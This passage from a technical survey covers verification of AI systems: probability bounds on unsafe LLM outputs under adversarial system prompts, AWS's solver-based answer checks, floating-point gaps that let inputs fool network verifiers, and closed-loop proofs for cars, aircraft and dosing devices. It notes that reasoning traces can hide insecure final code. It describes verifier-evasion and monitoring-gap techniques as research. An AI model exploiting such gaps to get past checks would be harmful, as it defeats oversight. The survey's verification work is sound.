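A language model usually generates text at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each possible response to a given prompt has a definite probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound how likely the response is to satisfy a rule, such as "contains no private email address". A program called the oracle checks whether a complete response satisfies the rule.

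BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses. It repeatedly takes the most probable one that is still undecided and runs the model once to obtain the probabilities of every next token. If the response is already complete, the oracle checks it. At any time,

- the lower bound is the total probability of the responses that satisfy the rule
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that break it.

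Suppose a prompt asks for Bob's email address. BEAVER first finds a refusal with probability 0.54, so the lower bound is 0.54. It then finds a response that contains the address, with probability 0.24, which lowers the upper bound to 0.76. The remaining 0.22 is the probability of responses it has not yet classified. Both bounds are certain, whereas a statistical certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

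BEAVER extends the most probable partial response first. This is the fastest order for resolving everything above a chosen probability, because every partial response above that level must be extended and BEAVER extends no others before it stops. Ordinary sampling wastes work because it often draws the same response again.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. They paired ordinary requests with system prompts designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable response was provably below 90%, "safe" if it was provably at least 90%, and "open" otherwise.

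| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same limit on computation. On insecure code, the advantage was much smaller (592 prompts to 485), and almost half of all prompts remained unresolved.

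"Safe" is a weak label here, because a safe prompt may still produce an unacceptable response one time in ten. A stricter threshold would need a higher lower bound, which would take more computation.

Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt. To cover a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as a random sample from it and compute a confidence interval for the share that BEAVER classifies as risky. For private email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts are risky for each of the five models.

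They also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They selected cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, then bounded the probability that the final answer was also secure. The answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

The method needs the model's exact probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often keep private. Its results apply only to random sampling at temperature 1, the standard setting. Responses in the experiments were very short, at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The oracle can also be wrong. The toxicity oracle was Detoxify, itself a learned classifier, so the bounds describe what Detoxify accepts.

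Well-behaved models produce harmful text so rarely that plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on its probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this lower bound, while keeping it rigorous, by steering generation towards harmful text. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe.

### Checking an answer against written rules

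Some tools check each answer as the model produces it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a service for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses parental leave as an example. A language model first translates the policy document into logical rules such as

if full-time and employed for more than 12 months, then eligible for parental leave.

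Later, an employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. Language models translate this exchange into two facts (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible). An SMT solver then compares them with the rules and returns one of four main verdicts:

- Valid: the facts and rules imply the claim.
- Invalid: they imply that the claim is false.
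- Satisfiable: the claim could be true or false.
- Impossible: the facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another.

The service has to test for "impossible" first, because a contradiction logically implies every claim, including false ones.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the service and use an example to show how a solver can help. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot answers that the senior doesn't have enough money. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, although using them limits the discount to 25%. The price before tax, including the processing fee, is then $38.125. The senior pays $15 of it with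 credits that cost $9 and the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, which is within budget. The solver found a case like this, while two language models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

### Errors of translation and errors of deduction

AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. The solver also reports which rules it used, so another program can check the deduction. No comparable check exists for the translation, because the original text is in ordinary language.

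*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) breaks down the errors of a similar tool, which checks whether a response follows its instructions. In all 23 cases where the tool wrongly accepted a response, the language model GPT-4.1 had altered the text before passing it to the checker. Of 18 wrong rejections, 12 came from the language model's judgements about meaning. The rest came from faulty checkers, an invented requirement and another altered text, and no error of either kind came from logical deduction.

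To catch mistranslations, Amazon's service uses three language models to translate the same exchange and a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. By default, all three must agree. This detects errors that differ between models but misses any error that all three share.

The translation of the policy into rules can also be wrong. An and colleagues describe an airline policy that gives no refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later section makes an exception for passengers denied boarding. The translated rules included both statements but did not mark the second as an exception, so the check returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding.

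Other errors arise because the rules have no term for something in the text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may mark this claim as valid. It reports untranslated parts separately, and the developer must decide how to handle them. The service reports problems but does not block the answer. It also does not detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text.

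### What Amazon's accuracy figures measure

AWS released Automated Reasoning checks to all customers in August 2025. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure in June 2026.

An and colleagues give more detail. They checked 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 decisions, against policies that no person had corrected:

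| | Service says "valid" | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer is not valid | 10 | 548 |

The paper reports 99.4% "soundness", which it defines as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (10 of the 1,689 were). Unlike a verifier's soundness, this measure allows some wrong approvals, and a program that never approved anything would score 100%.

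The service's other results are weaker. Ten of its 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. When three language models judged the answers directly and all had to agree, they approved 32.4% of the valid answers, and 7.6% of their approvals were wrong. So the solver-based service made somewhat fewer errors per approval but approved less than half as many valid answers.

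An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval is worse than sending a question to a human. They also chose their measure because customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. But a person who receives an approved answer needs the other figure, 5.6%.

Requiring agreement among three translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. Correcting the rules by hand helped more. For the policy of the airline Ryanair, several hours of work raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. But the test had only 62 questions, and the corrected version approved 20 answers. Even if the questions were a random sample, 20 approvals without an error would show only that the error rate among approvals is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.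 About two-thirds of the questions were also available while people were correcting the rules.

A developer can return the solver's feedback to the chatbot and let it try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But each new attempt is another chance for a mistranslation to pass. In a separate experiment with up to ten rounds, the service approved 23.6% of the final answers. One automatic judge disagreed with about 43% of those approvals, and another with about 26%. These judges often reject valid answers, so the true error rate is uncertain.

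### Testing the translation itself

Checking the grammar of a translation from text into logic is routine, but *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, calls checking its meaning an open challenge. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two formulas. If the formulas differ, the method looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on two Texas legal codes. Agreement between the formulas is evidence of a good translation but not proof, because the later steps may reproduce an error made in the first, such as translating "at least five hours" as "more than five hours".

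*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. It can also abstain. But an ambiguous sentence may have several acceptable readings. Under Ryanair's policy, for example, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. A translation could match either reading, and only the airline can decide which it meant.

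## Why a proof about a network can fail for the running software

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The program that runs the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of most operations, so a correct proof about the function may not hold for the program. Unlike the bugs that SoundnessBench exposed, this failure does not require a mistake in the verifier.

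### Rounding makes the order of additions matter

Programs usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only every second one just above it. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls in a gap, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2⁵³. A program that works from left to right therefore gets

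2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

The result of a calculation can depend on how many bits the software uses for each number. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Double precision also gives 1, but single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use, gives 0.

Each unit in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the platform the program runs on. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) compared 75 platforms. Results for the same trained network and input differed between platforms, and sometimes between runs on the same platform. On ordinary processors, the main cause was how the software used instructions that handle several numbers at once. On graphics processors, it was which convolution algorithm the software chose while running.

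Szász and colleagues found that batch size, the number of images a program processes together, can also change the order of additions on the same hardware and library. Libraries that always add in the same order can prevent such variation, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they make networks slower and take considerable engineering work.

### Bounds that miss the program's answer

Verifiers also round their calculations. In interval arithmetic, well-designed verifiers round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that this interval can still exclude the value the program returns. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds hold for the exact function, from practical soundness, where they hold for every value the deployed program can return.

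Suppose a verifier bounds 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right. It gets [0, 0] and then [1, 1], which contains the exact value, 1. But a program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 outwards to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ would then have given [0, 2], which contains both the exact value and the program's result.

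Interval bounds generally contain the program's output if the program always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the bounds may miss a possible output. A verifier could instead search for the order that gives the lowest result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give that result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

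Using exact arithmetic in the verifier or in a proof checker does not solve the problem, because the result still describes the exact function. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for deployed networks. They do not propose a sound one, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about the software and hardware, such as a fixed order of operations.

### Contradictory verdicts in the competition

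Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. For example, the small network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) satisfies the claim that y > 0 for every x in [−1.49995, 1.49995], because y never drops below 0.00005 on that interval.

Suppose a competition accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the permitted range, much as the verification competition did before 2026. If one tool proves the claim and another submits x = 1.5, where y = 0, as a counterexample, both count as correct.

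The 2026 rules exclude x = 1.5, but a tool could still submit x = 1.49995. At that input, y is 0.00005, which is within the remaining output tolerance, so this tool and the one that proved the claim would both earn full points.

Ladner and colleagues kept the output tolerance because a real counterexample near the boundary can give slightly different outputs in the tool and the reference program. Their reference program was a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor.

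The new rule makes each decision repeatable, but it does not settle which answer is correct for inputs very near the boundary. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so such an input may be a counterexample in ONNX Runtime but not in exact arithmetic, or the reverse.

Such cases seem to be rare. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated two older competition benchmarks into C code and retested the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 violated properties, while all 11 counterexamples for the other two failed.

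### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Small rounding differences change the predicted class only when the top scores are almost tied. Schlögl and colleagues give an example with two pictures of clothing. For the first, two Intel processors and one AMD processor returned "shirt", with confidence values that differed only in the eighth decimal place. For the second, the Intel processors returned "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, while the AMD processor returned "coat" with 0.49999996.

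An attacker can look for near-ties even without changing the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, darkened test images until a complete verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched the edge of the perturbation set and found images that the running program misclassified, although the verifier had proved that none existed. The images depended on how the software computed convolutions, so each implementation needed its own search.

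Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, also leave the network unchanged and construct inputs whose predicted class depends on which mathematical library runs the network. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute of one of the researchers, gives the example of an image that might be a "cat" with Intel's library and a "dog" with Nvidia's.

Ordinary images are much less likely to produce false certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined three image classifiers running in single precision, using a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. A search that could start from specially chosen images found false certificates, but only for perturbations of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked every certified test image and refuted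 none of the certificates, though the attack could have missed some failures.

Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier to make rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. This time the attack refuted 24 of them. On altered versions of the other two networks, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) and 370 certificates (7.9%).

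Rounding is unlikely to make a proof fail for a network that comes from a trusted source and runs in single or double precision with wide margins. A badly chosen perturbation set is a more serious concern. Rounding matters much more for a network from an untrusted supplier, because a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect that someone has magnified the rounding errors.

The verdict "proved" also does not show how far the correct class's score is above the others. A complete verifier gives the same verdict whether the worst-case margin is 0.5 or 10⁻⁹. A user who obtains a lower bound on the margin can compare it with the likely rounding error.

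### A certificate with an allowance for rounding

Murray's certifier makes this comparison automatically. It builds on Lipschitz-based certification, which uses a bound on how fast a network's output can change. Let m(x) be the score of the predicted class minus a rival class's score, and let L be a number such that moving the input by a distance r changes m by at most Lr. If m(x) > Lε for every rival, the predicted class cannot change within distance ε of x.

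This argument fails for the running program, because rounding can make its output jump even between two almost identical inputs. Murray therefore applies L only to the exact function and adds two allowances:

m̂(x) > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the program computes, E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε of x. If Lε is 0.40 and E₁ and E₂ are each 0.03, the computed margin must exceed 0.46. A margin of 0.45 would pass the original check but fails this one.

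The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds some of its own. When a program adds n products, the new error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute values,

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. This limit holds for any order of addition, so the certifier does not need to know the program's order. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, where u is 2⁻⁵³, it allows an error of about 6 in either direction, which easily covers both 0 and 1. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

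Before releasing a network, a developer can tighten the allowances by also running it in double precision and measuring how far the two versions differ. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision.

| Task | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
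| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values and its overall size is large compared with ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values, while Lε does not. Network size does not explain the exception, because the 62-class character network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

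The certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of a few seconds to a few minutes for each network. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, proved almost nothing in its single-precision mode on four of the five image networks.

In double precision, Murray's method lost no certificates because of the allowances. In half precision (16 bits), it certified nothing. It covers fully connected networks with activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU, but not networks that use the sigmoid. It also assumes that the program rounds each operation in the standard way, so it does not cover software that merges several operations into one or uses special hardware routines. Murray proved the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has no such proof.

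### Verifying the program itself

Manino and colleagues instead verify the code that runs the network. They convert each network into a C program, which fixes the number format and the order of operations. They state the specification as an assumption about the inputs and an error that the program must never reach. General software verifiers can check these programs because they already model how C code handles floating-point numbers.

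Even a one-line function can behave differently in code. SoftSign, an activation function, is x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x increases. In single precision, it does:

- At x = 15, the denominator is 16 and the result is 0.9375.
- At x ≈ 15.00000286, the denominator should be about 16.00000286, but the program rounds it up to about 16.00000381. The result is about 0.93749994.

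SoftSign's output fell when its input rose. This one drop is tiny, but a proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases does not apply to the code.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks with known answers, to measure how well software verifiers handle such programs. The tasks range from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For functions of one variable, the researchers often found the answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes per task. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of tasks, wrong on 3% and undecided on the rest.

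CBMC solved the most tasks, with 371 correct verdicts, but it also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 162 without an error. Earlier versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong verdicts on these tasks. Its developers traced these errors to a faulty algorithm, which they noticed only when the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

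Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of tasks about single layers, but only 3% of those about control networks from the neural network competition. It solved none about the competition's networks for predicting how systems such as aircraft and robots move. On networks that encode logic puzzles, it solved 7.6% of tasks, whereas four specialised verifiers settled every query of this kind in the 2026 competition.

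Mathematical functions such as the exponential also cause problems because their rounding depends on the library. When the researchers included the source code of one library, this eliminated almost all the wrong verdicts that CBMC and another verifier, Pinaka, gave on the affected tasks, but few of the correct ones.

A successful proof applies to one C program, and only if the compiler preserves the program's arithmetic. Such a proof suits small devices that run exactly that code. It does not cover a server that runs the same network through PyTorch on a graphics processor.

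### Fixed-point and quantised networks

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by using quantised networks, which restrict numbers to a small set of values. In fixed-point arithmetic, for example, every number is a whole multiple of the same small step. Adding them is exact as long as every total fits in the available range, so the order of addition does not matter. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues also see quantised networks as a possible way to achieve soundness in practice.

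The limited range of fixed-point numbers can still cause problems. Suppose a format holds whole numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. Calculated from left to right, 100 + 100 − 100 then gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. Widening the range leaves fewer bits for fractions. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) addresses this by keeping the network's internal values in a region where they are unlikely to overflow. It also describes solvers that can reason about fixed-point arithmetic directly.

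Verification remains hard in the worst case when a network is quantised. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that checking linear constraints on a quantised network is NP-complete, just as it is in exact arithmetic. An earlier result had suggested that quantised networks were harder to verify, a difference they attribute to specifications that refer to individual bits.

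Developers often quantise a network after training it. Like retraining, this changes the weights, so they need to verify the quantised version using the rounding and overflow rules of the device that will run it.

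## From a checked network to a whole system in service

Even a proof that allows for rounding covers only one run of a network. A vehicle's controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. To conclude anything about the vehicle, engineers also need a model of how it moves, limits on its sensors' errors, and a reliable way to translate metres or degrees into the numbers the network receives.

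### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide a proof about a whole program into three lemmas:

1. The trained network has a certain property, stated in terms of its input and output numbers.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, has a second property, stated in real-world units.
3. Any program that uses a component with the real-world property is safe. For example, a car stays on the road.

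A neural network verifier can prove the first lemma. An interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step, suits the third. Neither tool suits the second. Verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion code, and in a theorem prover someone would have to write out the network's property by hand, which can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this missing link the embedding gap. People currently write the specification three times, for training, verification and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions agree.

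Cordeiro and colleagues describe software that represents a yes-or-no input as 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Allowing only these two values makes verification slower, so people usually let the verifier consider everything in between. It may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value that has no meaning in the real program.

Vehicle is a language and compiler meant to close the gap. The user writes one specification in real-world units, including the conversion, and Vehicle translates it for all three kinds of tool.

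### A car in a crosswind

The main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with wind from the side. At each time step:

- The wind speed changes by s, which is at most 1 in either direction.
- The car's sideways position p changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
- The sensor returns a reading m = p + e, where the error e is at most 0.25 in either direction.
- The network receives the latest two readings and returns c, a change in velocity.

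The car is on the road as long as p lies between −3 and 3. Let p₁ and p₂ be its last two positions. If the wind and velocity stayed the same, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one, so its next position is

p₃ = 2p₂ − p₁ + c + s.

The network sees readings instead of positions. Replacing each p with m − e gives

p₃ = (c + 2m₂ − m₁) − 2e₂ + e₁ + s.

The sensor errors add at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1, which leaves 1.25 of the 3 metres between the centre and the edge. The car therefore stays on the road if

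|c + 2m₂ − m₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues require exactly this of the network. In the theorem prover Agda, they prove by induction that it keeps the car on the road for any number of steps. The induction also needs a safe start, such as a car at rest in the middle of the road with no wind.

The program converts each reading m, in metres, to (m + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues show that Vehicle turns the specification into two queries for Marabou. Both require the converted readings x₀ (latest) and x₁ (previous) to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One query adds the constraint 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 and the other adds 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25, where y is the network's output. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the specification.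 Someone who wrote the queries by hand and forgot the conversion might let x₀ run from −3.25 to 3.25, which would include readings up to 30 metres from the centre.

Vehicle then exports the result to Agda, with a digital fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

### What the car proof assumes

The limits on wind and sensor error are explicit in the theorem, but other assumptions are built into the model. The car carries out every command immediately and in full, and the wind has no maximum strength. If the wind rose by 1 at every step, after 20 steps it would push the car sideways by 20 metres per step. The proof would still hold, because the model lets the car build up a similar velocity in the opposite direction, which no real car could do.

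The network's task is also easy. Its output only has to stay within 1.25 of the formula m₁ − 2m₂, and a program that used the formula itself would be safer. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the example a "toy scenario" and note that a real controller would also have to reach its destination and avoid obstacles.

Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it, because Vehicle does not yet import proof certificates. The developers proved that Vehicle correctly translates specifications into verifier queries, but they have no such proof for the export to theorem provers.

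The follow-up paper *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to the provers Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and contains an example that shows why the export matters. In the printed Rocq file, the conversion is written as x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8. Rocq divides before it adds, so the file describes a network that receives x + 0.5, which is not what Marabou checked. The Agda file in the same paper has the correct brackets.

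### Safety without a time limit

Most automatic tools for systems with neural controllers use reachability analysis, which bounds the set of states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each bound is slightly too wide and becomes the starting point for the next, so the errors accumulate. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues report that such proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. Induction avoids this accumulation because it needs an argument about only one step.

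They use it for a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The verified property is

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

The device must also wait between doses at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The concentration from earlier doses is then falling when the next dose arrives, so the total cannot exceed the limit. Marabou checked the network, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines established the rest.

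This theorem rules out overdoses in a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood. It does not show that the treatment works, because a network that always gave a dose of zero would also satisfy the specification.

### ACAS Xu as a complete system

The ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict" concerns one output of one network. The whole system has 45 networks. Together they take up about 3 megabytes and would replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). The system switches between networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, so one network may correctly advise a turn now and another may advise turning back a few seconds later. Proving a property of every network separately therefore does not rule out a collision.

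In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input. They made the task easy for the system by assuming that its sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

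Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks, which leaves a finite number of inputs to try. It then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep only those at which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
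4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to the start of an encounter, the researchers replay it without rounding.

The method usually found collisions in less than a minute, and replays confirmed that the collisions also occurred with the original system. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steered it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder barely changed, but the angle given to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

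Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the same number of encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions, or about one in every 14 batches. The aircraft with the system flew slower than 453 feet per second in every collision the simulations found, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

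Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when that aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. A real aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way to benefit from the proof. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on can close by up to 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

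*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had earlier proved closed-loop safety for two simpler, open designs inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. Bak and Tran point out that the proof for one of them, HorizontalCAS, assumed a single fixed speed for each aircraft.

### TaxiNet as a table of probabilities

A camera makes the closed loop much harder to analyse, because the verifier would need a description of every image the camera could produce. The earlier taxiing study used an image generator. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead replaced both the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates.

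Researchers studied an experimental Boeing system whose network, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. They grouped distances into five classes and headings into three, then counted the network's errors on 11,108 labelled images. Of 7,035 images from an aircraft heading straight, the network classified 4,748 correctly (67.5%), 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right. Their model of the whole system draws each estimate at random, using these frequencies as probabilities. A simple controller then chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves to a new distance and heading class. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

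When an aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the network classifies its position correctly with probability 0.842 and its heading correctly with probability 0.675. The controller therefore keeps it straight only 61% of the time, including the few cases where two errors cancel out.

The researchers also tested a guard that rejects an image if activity inside the network matches patterns linked to large errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. The published probabilities imply these risks over the first three steps:

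| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turning too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

These numbers rest on the strong assumption that errors at successive steps are independent, but glare or a worn line can affect many images in a row. If an error occurs in 10% of images, the probability of three in a row is 0.1% when the errors are independent, and up to 10% when they share a cause. Similarly, ten rejections in a row by the guard would almost never happen if they were independent, but a dirty lens could easily cause them.

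Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images represent the conditions in service. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but this took more than two hours for all but the shortest runs. The calculation left out errors that never appeared in the data, although such errors may be rare rather than impossible. The researchers write that the network does not confuse left with right, but their table records eight images on which it did.

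### Later models of perception

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark scenes. For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the excerpted results show 964 correct readings out of 1,056 (91%) in bright scenes, but only 499 out of 1,147 (44%) in dark ones. A single table for both would understate accuracy in bright scenes and overstate it in dark ones.

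Another response is to replace each estimated probability with a range. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build provably conservative models this way and test them on automatic braking with an object detector in a driving simulator.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) again use generated images in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, to analyse a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of greyscale images, their method proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With their own generator of colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825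 remained undecided, mostly because the researchers had not analysed them yet.

A failure in a cell doesn't necessarily mean the network misjudged the distance. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, so no controller could prevent a collision from a shorter distance.

These proofs cover every sequence of images that the generator can produce, including one in which poor lighting never improves, without assuming that errors are independent. But they apply to the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. All their training and test images came from simulators.

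### What the rules ask for

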